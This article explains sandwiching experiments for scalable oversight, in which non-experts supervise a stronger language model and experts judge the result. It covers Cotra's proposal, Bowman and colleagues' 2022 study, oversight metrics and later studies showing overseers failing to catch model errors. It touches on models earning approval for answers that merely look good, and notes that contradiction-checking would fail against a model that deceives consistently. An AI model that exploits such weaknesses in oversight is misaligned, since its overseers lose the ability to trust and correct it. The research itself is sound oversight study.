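# Sandwiching experiments: non-experts overseeing a stronger model, with experts as the check

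## What a sandwiching experiment is and where the idea came from

A sandwiching experiment tests whether people can supervise an AI model that is better than they are at some task. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts step in only at the end, to judge how well the non-experts did. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021, and researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran a first, simplified version in 2022.

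### Why the problem is hard to study directly

Developers steer today's language models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training then makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, note that this works very well when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. It breaks down, in their example, when a model produces a million lines of complicated code. No human reader could reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so raters could only reward what looks good to them.

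Scalable oversight means supervising a model reliably even where it is better at the task than its supervisors. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used the term more narrowly in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for the problem of having too little time to evaluate a model's work thoroughly. Someone who spent a few hours inspecting an office could say how well an AI agent had cleaned it, but nobody can do that for every training example, so training relies on signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. More time or more staff would ease that problem, but would not help much with the harder case of tasks that people judge badly even with perfect information and plenty of time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey, treats that case separately.

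Hiring better experts helps only up to a point. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the problem that expertise gets narrower as tasks get harder. Eventually, no single person can vouch for a whole answer.

Testing a remedy is hard for two reasons. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues gave the first in Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022): no system yet exceeded human abilities across the board. Models have improved a great deal since then, but none beats every expert at everything, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes the abilities of human and AI scientists as complementary. The second reason is that if a system did outdo every expert, nobody could check whether its supervisors had got things right.

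Irving and Askell (2019) had already faced this problem in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They wanted to know whether ordinary people can judge a debate between two AI systems that argue for opposing answers. Debate is meant for questions that have no other source of truth, because if there were one, developers could train on it. But without one, an experimenter can't tell whether the debate ended in the right answer. Their solution was to start with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not.

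The language models of 2019 could not handle real arguments, so Irving and Askell proposed putting people in every role. Two specialists would debate a question from their own field in front of a layperson, with one of them assigned to lie. They tried this informally on theoretical computer science. In the first debate, the layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest specialist never noticed the misunderstanding. For the second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. Recchia and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, credit Cotra with sandwiching and say that Irving and Askell prefigured it. That seems fair, since the 2019 proposal already had the lay judge, the better-informed advisers and the withheld answer, and lacked only the AI model.

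### Cotra's proposal

By 2021 there was a suitable model, OpenAI's GPT-3. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) considered using it for advice on what to do when ill. GPT-3's training text included a vast amount about symptoms and remedies, and its responses to certain prompts hinted that it could use this material well. It could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. By default it did not, because it had been trained to continue a piece of text the way some random internet user might. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

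Cotra called such models narrowly superhuman, meaning that they outperform some sizeable group of people at some task. They didn't have to outperform everyone, and doing so wasn't enough for her purposes. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human, but the rules of Go determine who has won, and that signal alone can train the program to its full strength. Cotra was interested in what she called fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice, summarising or writing stories, where no formula can score the output and the training signal has to come from people.

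The nearest existing work was a 2020 project at OpenAI in which human feedback trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries came out better than those the posters had written themselves. The workers who rated the summaries could, however, still tell good ones from bad, so the model had not really gone beyond its supervisors. Cotra's suggestion for going a step further was to place a model between a less capable and a more capable group of people, and then to find a way for the less capable group to reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. She gave three examples:

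- **Coding.** Expert software engineers train a model, through demonstrations and feedback, to write short functions that solve simple puzzles. The researchers then look for a process that gets the same performance out of people who cannot code, or who could not solve the puzzles themselves.
- **Expert question answering.** Specialists in a field such as economics or physics train a model to answer long-form questions. People who know very little about the field then try to match the result.
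- **Translation.** People fluent in both English and French train a translation model. The challengers are fluent in one of the languages and have little more than a dictionary for the other.

In all of these, the experts first produce a trained model. That model shows what the system can do under good supervision, and the non-experts' version has to perform as well.

Cotra did not claim to know how the non-experts would manage, but she guessed they would need some mixture of models trained to explain technical terms or to find and summarise relevant papers, large problems split among many people, explanations in terms they already understand, and better training. She insisted that the method must not rely on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject in a way that would not carry over to other subjects. A company that wanted a good medical chatbot would hire doctors. Sandwiching deliberately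 rules that out, and Cotra acknowledged that this makes the job much harder than it needs to be from a commercial point of view. She also said the idea was not original to her, writing that people at OpenAI and DeepMind had been thinking along similar lines.

### The three roles

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental protocol with three parties.

The *non-experts* understand what the task is and want to do it well, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge. Without help, they can neither perform the task reliably nor oversee a model that performs it. They must use the model to get the task done reliably and build justified confidence that they have done so. They may not use anything that comes from the experts, including live advice and existing written material. In the health example, people with no clinical training would have to prompt or train a model until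 it gave only appropriate advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical journal. They might put each question to the model in many different ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with consistent, sensible-sounding reasons. Bowman and colleagues suggest this as an obvious first try but note that it is not guaranteed to work.

The *model* has most or all of the skill the task requires, but in a straightforward evaluation it does clearly worse than the experts.

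The *experts* have everything they need to judge the model's work and make an honest effort to do so. Their evaluation is the best supervision available for the task, and they serve only as a reference.

The protocol was still in use in 2026, when *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* applied it to software planning with the same three roles. The non-expert is a user who wants software but cannot fully specify the requirements or check what the model produces. The expert evaluates the output but takes no part in producing it. The experiment measures success by how close the result under non-expert supervision comes to the result under expert supervision.

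The description of the model depends on a distinction between what a model is capable of and what it does when simply asked. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if some small or moderate intervention makes it perform well, such as fine-tuning (a little further training) or putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The reasoning is that such an intervention can't teach the model very much, so it must already have had most of the knowledge. They call a model *misaligned* if it is capable in this sense but does poorly when simply asked. The term covers GPT-3 imitating a Reddit user, for example, and doesn't imply hidden goals or deception.

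The distinction matters when the non-clinicians end up with poor advice. If a model trained by doctors also gives poor advice, the model lacked the knowledge, and no method of oversight could have brought it out. If the doctors' version does well, the non-clinicians' method of oversight was at fault.

### Two loops, and why the first attempt has to work

A full sandwiching project runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model, look at the results, and try again until they are convinced that it does the task properly. The experts examine the model only after that, in the outer loop, and compare its behaviour with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision.

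In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to revise the oversight method, then send the non-experts through the inner loop again. The outer loop ends with a conclusion about whether any version of this type of method is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often the method fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

It matters that the non-experts decide when to stop, because people who supervise a model that is better than everyone will have no experts to tell them when it is safe to rely on it. If they rely on it too early, they will discover the mistake only through the harm it causes. In the experiment, the experts catch the same mistake before it does any harm. Bowman and colleagues therefore aim for a method that lets people run the inner loop confidently and correctly on the first attempt, with no feedback from the outer loop. A method that reached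 expert quality only after five rounds of expert correction would not meet this goal.

There is some tension here, since the researchers use expert verdicts to develop the method in the first place. A method polished over many rounds on medical questions may have absorbed a good deal about medical questions in particular. Bowman and colleagues ask for success across a wide range of tasks and with increasingly capable models, and a task that played no part in developing the method would be the fairest test of it. (Cotra expected methods that pass such tests to keep working once models overtake the best experts, which is a separate and more contested claim.)

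### Two common shortcuts

The full design takes a lot of resources because it requires a model that the participants can retrain, experts on hand, and many rounds. Bowman and colleagues therefore proposed two ways to relax it, and much of the later work uses one or both.

One simplified version of the experiment leaves the model as it is. The non-experts may talk to the model but may not fine-tune it or inspect its inner workings. They aim to do the task as well as possible with the model's help, rather than to produce a model that does it well alone. Bowman and colleagues argue that a success here is nearly as strong a result as a success in the full design, because people who can reliably get good answers from a model could probably use those answers to train it afterwards. They can conclude less from a failure, because retraining might still have worked.

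The other relaxation replaces the live experts with an answer key. If the task consists of multiple-choice questions with known answers, a script can do the marking. This is cheap and quick, but it gives up Cotra's original yardstick, which was how well the model could have done under expert supervision. It also restricts the research to questions with one clear answer, unlike the fuzzy tasks Cotra had in mind.

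Bowman and colleagues wanted researchers to begin with both relaxations and to drop them as promising methods emerged.

### Measuring success

When the questions have an answer key, a few percentages can summarize the outcome of an experiment. In an invented example, non-experts answer 50% of the questions correctly on their own, experts answer 90%, and the model alone answers 80%. Non-experts working with the model answer 74% correctly, which is their *assisted accuracy*.

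*Gap recovered* is the share of the distance between non-experts and experts that the assistance closes:

gap recovered = (assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unassisted accuracy)

Here that is (74 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 60%. Zero means the help made no difference, and 100% means the non-experts did as well as the experts. The measure follows the "performance gap recovered" of Burns and colleagues, who replaced the human supervisor with a weaker model and likened their set-up to sandwiching. Their upper limit was the strong model's score after training on correct answers, which is closer to Cotra's yardstick than a human expert's score is.

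A gap recovered of 60% sounds like a success. But the non-experts would have done better by accepting whatever the model said, which would have given them 80% and a gap recovered of 75%. *Gain over deference* picks this up:

gain over deference = assisted accuracy − accuracy of simply accepting the model's answers

In the example it is 74 − 80, or minus 6 percentage points. The non-experts learned a lot from the model, but their oversight lowered accuracy because they spoiled more answers than they corrected.

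Gain over deference is not enough by itself either, so good oversight has to do well on both measures. Suppose the same people use a weaker model that gets 56% alone, and together they reach 62%. The gain is now plus 6 points, so their judgement added something. But they have recovered only 30% of the gap, and nobody should trust the resulting answers where an expert is needed.

A negative gain is a real risk. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). In a sandwiching experiment, the model is better than the person by design, so the second comparison is close to gain over deference. An earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments found the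 same pattern, and according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, it also found that human involvement often lowered performance where the AI already did better than the person.

These averages cover very different tasks, and most of the experiments behind them were not about oversight, so they don't predict how any particular method will do. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, with only small human checks. Still, only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that had tested the AI alone. For the rest, nobody can tell whether the people improved the AI's results or made them worse. Bowman and colleagues tested their model alone in 2022, and their assisted non-experts did better than it did.

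## The first experiment: non-experts questioning a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues published the first sandwiching experiment in November 2022. They took two shortcuts, keeping the model fixed and using an answer key in place of live experts. In their simple oversight method, people chatted with an AI assistant however they liked, then answered a multiple-choice question themselves.

The researchers chose this method as an obvious starting point and did not expect it to work in the end. The experiment had to show that careful people do badly at the task alone, because otherwise there would be no gap to study. It also had to show that the same people do much better with the model's help, because debate and most other proposed methods depend on such help too.

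### Two tasks with different gaps

One task was MMLU, a benchmark from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. Many of the questions require specialist knowledge that the participants lack but the model may have picked up in training, which makes this an expertise gap.

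The other task was QuALITY, a reading benchmark. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read stories and articles of about 5,000 words and write questions that nobody could answer by skimming. To check this, they gave one group of readers 45 seconds with the text and another group unlimited time. Writers earned a bonus when most of the hurried readers got a question wrong and the unhurried readers got it right. About half of the final questions met this standard.

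An educated English speaker can answer QuALITY questions after reading the whole text, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but Bowman and colleagues gave participants only five minutes. This created an information gap, because participants had the ability to answer but not the time to read everything. They could still search the text on the screen to check the assistant's claims. On MMLU, they had little to check claims against except their own knowledge and further answers from the same assistant.

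### The model and the participants

The chat assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers, though Bowman and colleagues report that all of them made a serious effort and sent back pages of comments.

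The results leave out two of the ten participants, one from each group, who did far better alone than the others. On MMLU, one scored 84%, while the rest of the group averaged 57%. On QuALITY, the other scored 89%, while the rest averaged 49%. Both also beat the model's best score. Bowman and colleagues could not entirely rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two, they thought that one was very good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

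Leaving out these two participants makes sense, because someone who beats the model is not a non-expert in the sense the design requires. Including them would have raised the unassisted averages considerably, to about 63% and 57%, and left less room for the assistant to help. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that dropping strong participants makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help makes no difference.

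### How a session worked

The screen showed a chat window next to the question, its four options and a five-step confidence scale that ran from 25% (a pure guess) to certainty. On MMLU, the assistant received the question only if the participant typed or pasted it in. On QuALITY, the software put the story into the chat as the first message. QuALITY also had a timer, which submitted whatever answer the participant had selected when the five minutes ran out.

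Participants also had a reset button, which cleared the conversation from the assistant's memory but left it visible to them. In earlier trials, the assistant had tended to avoid contradicting itself, so after one mistake it often gave later replies that were consistent with the mistake. Resetting let participants ask again without the first answer influencing the second.

The instructions for the reading task warned participants that they would get less than three quarters of the questions right if they just asked the assistant for the answers, so they knew from the start roughly how unreliable it was. The researchers wanted to know whether people could reach 80 or 90%. The instructions suggested asking the assistant for quotations, a summary, the best arguments for or against each option, or a critique of its own earlier replies.

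The participants saw the correct answer after each question. This departs from the sandwiching design, but Bowman and colleagues allowed it so that people could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. They doubted that it taught anyone much about the subjects, because the questions were so varied. Two of the four MMLU participants and three of the four QuALITY participants did better in the second half of their assisted questions than in the first, but the average improvement was only 0.7%. Everyone did the assisted questions first, so any subject knowledge they picked up would have raised their unassisted scores and made the assistant look less useful.

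However, that order of work does not account for another kind of learning. People also learned from the answers how far to trust the assistant on different sorts of question, and this was useful only while they had the assistant. Comparing the two halves suggests that this learning helped little later on, but it can't show what people learned in the first ten or twenty questions.

### The scores

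Bowman and colleagues tested the model alone in three ways. First, they gave it the question and took the option letter it rated most likely. Second, they showed it five solved examples before the question, which raised its accuracy on MMLU from 57.2% to 61.9%. They didn't do this on QuALITY because the stories were too long. Third, they had the model reason step by step 20 times. A second model, trained to predict which text people prefer, picked the best of the 20 attempts, and the first model used it to answer. This "best-of-20" method scored highest on both tasks.

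| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Participants alone, group vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best-of-20 | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, group vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both tasks, the average participant with the assistant beat the participants alone and the model alone. No assisted participant scored 71% or lower. Bowman and colleagues did not report gap recovered, but the table gives what is needed:

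MMLU: (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) = 55%

QuALITY: (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) = 63%

Accepting the best-of-20 model's answers would have recovered 26% of the gap on MMLU and 41% on QuALITY. The gain over deference was 9.8 percentage points on MMLU and 9.9 on QuALITY. The gains appear almost twice as large when measured against the model asked directly, but that is the weaker comparison.

The group vote combined the answers of all four participants, giving more weight to those who were more confident. On QuALITY, the unassisted group scored 50.0% and the assisted group 86.0%, which closed 83% of the gap between the unassisted group and the experts. On MMLU, assistance closed 50% of the gap, but the unassisted group scored 66.0%, slightly more than the best-of-20 model. The participants fitted the sandwiching design individually, because each scored below the model, but the group did not.

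The expert figures are less certain than the rest of the table. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile test-taker's score where an exam had published one and what they called an educated guess elsewhere, which gave about 89.8%. If the true figure were 85%, the gap recovered on MMLU would be 65% instead of 55%, and if it were 95%, it would be 48%. For QuALITY, Pang and colleagues measured the 93.5% by having three new annotators, who were not experts, answer each of 367 questions with no time limit and scoring the majority vote. That is a sensible upper reference for an information gap, where the "expert" is someone who has read the story.

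Hendrycks and colleagues had already reported that crowdworkers with no special training got 34.5% of MMLU questions right, although Bowman and colleagues believed they were the first to put the questions to human participants. The participants Surge recruited got 57.2% right, even excluding the best participant, so they were well-informed non-experts, which matters when explaining the result.

### How people questioned the assistant

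Participants described their tactics in notes, which Bowman and colleagues read alongside the transcripts. On MMLU, people learned to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Several found it better to ask for definitions and individual facts before showing the assistant the whole question. One wrote that this kept them from being "primed into believing false answers". Bowman and colleagues connect this to a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that people and AI do worse together when the AI gives its answer before the person has tried the problem.

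Participants also turned each of the four options into a separate true-or-false question, reset the chat after each one, and looked for inconsistencies. Some asked the assistant to set out its steps. They found that it readily accepted corrections, which helped when they had spotted a real mistake, but it accepted their misunderstandings just as readily.

One participant combined these tactics on a question about a land sale. A deed restricted how buyers could divide the land, and the participant had to identify the type of provision. The assistant first answered with a legal term that was not among the options. The participant reset the chat, asked for definitions of three of the options, and then asked which of them would cover a limit on lot sizes. They then got a definition of the remaining option, reset the chat again, and pasted in the whole question. The assistant picked the same option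 both times, and it was correct.

On QuALITY, the most reliable tactic was to ask for a quotation and then search the story for it. Even a paraphrase usually contained an unusual word that led to the right paragraph. People found the assistant much more dependable on what happened in a story than on what the story meant. They rarely went through the options one at a time, presumably because of the time limit. Conversations on QuALITY averaged 6.3 turns and almost no resets, compared with 10.9 turns and two resets on MMLU.

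In one QuALITY transcript, the participant had to work out what a space-patrol captain had lost by spending a night in a pleasure palace. One of the options included a mugging. When the participant asked whether the captain ever got mugged, the assistant said yes, but then described him hunting down a pirate and mentioned no mugging. The participant chose a different option, which was correct. This looks like real oversight on a small scale, because someone who believed the assistant's "yes" would have been drawn towards a wrong answer.

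### Confident mistakes

The assistant raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. On QuALITY, people had been underconfident without help, and the increase brought their confidence close to their actual accuracy. On MMLU, they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident.

Calibration error is the average gap between how sure people say they are and how often they are right, taken over the five steps of the confidence scale. With the assistant, it fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU. For the assisted group vote on MMLU, it was even higher, at 18.

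The group's confidence was not much of a guide to which of its answers needed double-checking. Its vote came out at maximum confidence on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and 81% of those answers were right. On QuALITY, it did so on 89 questions, and 88% were right. These figures imply that the group made about 16 of its 22 mistakes on MMLU, and about 11 of its 14 on QuALITY, at maximum confidence. Throwing out every less confident answer would have raised accuracy by only two or three percentage points.

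The voting method probably made this worse. It multiplies the probabilities that participants give to each option, which is reasonable if they reached their views independently. If four people each choose the same option with 60% confidence, multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the group over 99% confidence. But the participants had all talked to the same assistant, so if it misled one of them, it could easily have misled the others in the same way.

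Bowman and colleagues print a conversation in which this kind of error occurred. The question asked which leadership style got the most work out of subjects in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant used the recommended method and put two of the options to the assistant as separate true-or-false questions, with a reset in between. The assistant rejected laissez-faire leadership, adding that democratic leadership had been the most productive, and then rejected authoritarian leadership. The participant chose democratic, but the correct answer was authoritarian.

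Resetting is effective against errors the assistant makes up on the spot, because those are likely to change between attempts. It is much less effective against errors the model learned from its training text, which can come back every time. The one warning sign in this conversation was that the assistant's last reply ranked "participative" leadership above both authoritarian and democratic leadership, which did not fit what it had said before. Noticing the mismatch would not have told the participant which answer was right, whereas on QuALITY they could have looked it up in the story.

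### The limits the researchers set on their result

Bowman and colleagues gave six reasons not to conclude that chat like this could oversee more capable systems:

- The two shortcuts limited what the experiment could show.
- Revealing the answers meant that participants did not have to decide for themselves when their method was good enough. For later experiments, they planned to let people practise on a different task instead.
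- People could get from the assistant only what it would say when asked. It may well have known more, and getting at the rest could take different incentives or tools for inspecting the model's inner workings.
- They had removed the two strongest participants.
- The method still produced confident mistakes, so nobody should use it where the stakes are high.
- Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect already had some training for the task. Oversight will matter most when a model is doing something further from its training.

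Bowman and colleagues claimed only that existing tasks and models fit the sandwiching design, and that a simple method already gives people substantial help. The experiment supports both claims. Their list does not include the separate question of whether the participants did better because they had judged the assistant's answers well.

### What the transcripts suggest

Recchia and colleagues took up that question in *Confirmation bias*. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that people succeeded partly because they cross-examined the assistant. If so, we might expect longer conversations to end in better answers. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts, and those from an unpublished replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model, and counted the messages people had sent on each question.

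On MMLU the pattern was reversed. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Each additional message was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages, and lower when they had reset the conversation at least once. The difference in message counts was larger in the replication, with 3.6 messages on correct answers and 5.8 on wrong ones.

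This pattern did not appear on QuALITY. The averages in the original data were 4.53 and 4.54 messages, and the small difference in the replication could easily have been due to chance.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that on MMLU, many people may have answered the questions they knew and gone with the model on the rest. This would be enough for the pair to beat both the person and the model alone, because each could answer some questions the other couldn't. It would not require anyone to spot a bad argument or notice that the model was wrong. They think this approach would have helped little on QuALITY, where people had not had time to read the story and so knew few answers, and that this explains why the pattern is missing there.

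The message counts are weaker evidence for this than they appear. People spend longer on questions they find hard, and they get more of those wrong, however skilfully they question the assistant. Showing that questioning did not help would require comparing short and long conversations about equally hard questions. The statistical tests also treat roughly 400 conversations as independent, although they came from four people answering the same 100 questions, so they provide less evidence than 400 independent conversations would.

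The rule also doesn't match what people did, since deferring to the assistant takes one message and they were sending four or five. It is more plausible that they cross-examined it but that, on MMLU, this added little to what they would have scored by answering on their own or deferring.

### How much the rule could explain

The size of the improvement gives a further check. The following calculation, which is in neither paper, estimates what people would have scored if they had done nothing except follow the rule.

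Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, getting 25% of those right. Their unassisted accuracy is then *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*). On MMLU it was 57.2%, which makes *k* about 0.43. Now let the same person defer to the model on everything they don't know, and write *m* for the model's accuracy:

accuracy under the rule = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *m*

The model asked directly got 57.2%, so the rule predicts 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or 75.6%. The participants actually scored 75.4%.

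For QuALITY, *k* is about 0.31. With a model that gets 59.2% right, the rule predicts that participants will score 72.0%. They scored 76.8%, nearly five points more, which fits the idea that they were doing something extra on the reading task, such as checking quotations against the story.

It would be easy to make too much of the match on MMLU. For one thing, it depends on which model score goes into the formula. People who asked the assistant to reason in steps were arguably getting something closer to its best-of-20 performance, and with those scores the picture is reversed:

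| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, model asked directly | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| Predicted, model best-of-20 | 80.4 | 77.3 |
| Observed | 75.4 | 76.8 |

The rule now fits QuALITY, but on MMLU the participants fell five points short of it. Chance alone could also move any of these scores by a few points, because each condition had only 100 questions and the questions with the assistant were different from those without it.

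The calculation makes two further assumptions. The first is that people can tell which answers they know, since someone who is confidently wrong will overrule the model when they shouldn't. The second is that the model does no worse on the questions people don't know than on the ones they do. This is doubtful, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too. If the model answered 80% of the questions people knew correctly, it would have to get only about 40% of the rest right to average 57.2%. The rule would then predict 66% on MMLU, and the other nine or ten points would have to come from the participants' judgement.

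So the rule could explain the whole improvement on MMLU, under assumptions that are simple but not obviously true. The participants may still have overseen the model successfully, but a score of 75.4% does not prove that they did.

### What happens when the model gets better

The rule also shows what can go wrong with stronger models. Subtracting the model's own accuracy from the formula leaves the gain over deference:

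gain over deference = *k* × (1 − *m*)

The gain comes entirely from questions where the person knows the answer and the model gets it wrong. With the 2022 model on MMLU, it is about 18 points. If the same people used a model that is right 95% of the time, they would score about 97% by following the rule, a gain of two points. Despite that high score, they would accept everything the model says on the 57% of questions where they don't know the answer, and so catch none of its errors on the questions that scalable oversight is meant for.

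The gain also shrinks when people know less. The crowdworkers who scored 34.5% on MMLU would have a *k* of about 0.13, and by following the rule they would have scored only five points above the 2022 model. On questions where people know nothing, they would only match the model's score. A free-chat experiment can therefore show a large or small gain depending on whom the researchers recruit, even if all the participants are equally poor at judging the model's answers.

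A larger study of people chatting with newer models suggests that the rule may even be too optimistic. In the main study of *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), 650 people answered MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some with an assistant. The assistant was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Having an assistant clearly helped. Among people who answered a question alone and then with the assistant, 54% of wrong answers became right, while only 10% of right answers became wrong.

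In mathematics, however, people using GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. Across all subjects, people with GPT-4o were less accurate than the model on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. People with Llama were less accurate than the model on 39% and more accurate on 44%. If people had followed the rule perfectly, their gain could have shrunk towards zero as the model improved, but could not have become negative.

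Part of the reason is that deferring to a chat assistant is harder than it sounds. Chang and colleagues examined over 300 conversations in which people got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly when given the full text. In 36% of them, the assistant gave the right answer and the person still submitted a different one. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. When the assistant didn't give the right answer, most people had asked something related instead of entering the question as written, and they had often left out information needed to solve it.

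Bowman's participants, like Chang's, had to put the MMLU questions to the assistant in their own way, and they still scored higher than the model alone. They had worked through 100 questions with feedback after each, while Chang's participants did nine with the assistant. Bowman's 2022 model was also wrong much more often than Chang's, which left more for people to correct.

Bowman and colleagues found what is usually called *human-AI complementarity*, where a person and a model together do better than either alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tried to produce this effect deliberately in a task where AI raters judged factual accuracy better than people did. With help from the AI, people rated better than they had without it, but still not as well as the AI. The combination beat both only when the researchers divided the cases between assisted people and the AI according to how confident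 the AI was.

This resembles answering or deferring, except that who handles a case depends on the model's confidence instead of the person's. It works only if the model tends to be right when it is confident. Bowman's 2022 assistant would have met this condition when asked directly, with a calibration error of six or seven points. Its best-of-20 form was more accurate but had a calibration error of 16 or 17 points.

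Questions that people know almost nothing about are a better test of whether they can judge a model's answers, because their own knowledge can barely raise their scores. Recchia and colleagues used such questions in their experiments, and people who chatted freely with a model were less accurate than the model alone.

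## Non-experts checking an answer the model has already given

Bowman's participants worked out their own answers and used the assistant as a source of information. In practice, overseers more often have to decide whether to accept an answer, code or a report that a model has already written. RLHF raters are in the same position.

The overseer usually also knows that the model tends to be right. Accepting everything is then a strong strategy, and oversight only adds something if it finds the exceptions without spoiling too much of the rest. Suppose the model is right on a share *m* of the questions. The overseer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but replaces a share *s* of its right answers with wrong ones. Then:

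gain over deference = *c* × (1 − *m*) − *s* × *m*

If the model is right 75% of the time, *c* must be more than three times *s* for the overseer to improve accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time, *c* must be more than 19 times *s*. In the 95% case, an overseer who spoiled one right answer in ten would lower accuracy even if they caught every mistake.

### Free chat on questions people could not answer

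*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on highly specialised questions. In the preliminary one, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had already put the questions to the overseen model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo from 2023, and they chose each person's four so that the model had answered exactly three correctly.

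Participants first estimated how likely each option was. They then talked to the model and revised their estimates, typically spending about seven minutes on a question. They could press a button to send the model the original question, and the instructions recommended the tactics that Bowman's participants had found useful. Before the chat, half of the participants also read two model-written arguments, one for each option.

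Before the chat, people got 55% right, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Afterwards, those who had only chatted got 69%, and those who had also read the arguments got 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%, so neither group did better than they would have by always accepting its answer, and the chat-only group did significantly worse.

According to the published figures, each person faced exactly one question that the model had got wrong, so there were 192 mistakes to correct. People corrected 72 of them, which makes *c* about 38%. Accuracy across both groups was 71%, which implies that people changed about 18% of the model's right answers to wrong ones. The corrections raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and the new errors lowered it by about 13.

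Some of the 72 corrections had little to do with oversight. In the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, the researchers reviewed each of these conversations. In 20, the model argued for the right answer during the chat, although it had given the wrong one beforehand. In another 12, people were right for reasons unrelated to anything they had learned from the model. For example, a few seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and others had found out nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from different replies, or did both.

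People corrected about one in five of the model's mistakes through what looks like real oversight. Recchia and colleagues warn that this may not last, because looking for contradictions will not work on a model whose false beliefs are consistent with each other, or on one that deceives people competently.

People who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong, and their trust in its answers rose less overall. This came from an exploratory analysis and needs a separate test, but it is still the most encouraging result of the experiment, because those are the questions where oversight matters. Offering a £6 bonus for a good method of questioning made no detectable difference.

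### Twenty minutes of research per question

Seven minutes with a chatbot and no other sources gives a person little chance to catch a mistake. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 UK freelancers who had already completed a small version of the task. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 two-option questions in contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Experts had written or adapted the questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the text into a search engine.

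For each question, participants gave a first estimate and then read a long answer by GPT-4, which they knew to be correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate that particular answer.

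GPT-4's answers, which participants read at the start, were wrong on 12 of the 48 questions, so accepting them all would have given a score of 75%. Participants each did about 16 hours of research and on average did no better, scoring 73% with the guidance and 74% without it.

The researchers had planned for enough participants to detect an improvement of about eight percentage points from the guidance. A rough calculation from the averages and spread of the scores puts the largest plausible benefit lower, at about one point. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with guidance did significantly worse than those without. The second wave showed no difference.

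The guidance also made people more sceptical of GPT-4, but only when it was right. People with guidance moved less towards its correct answers than people without guidance, while both groups moved equally towards its wrong answers.

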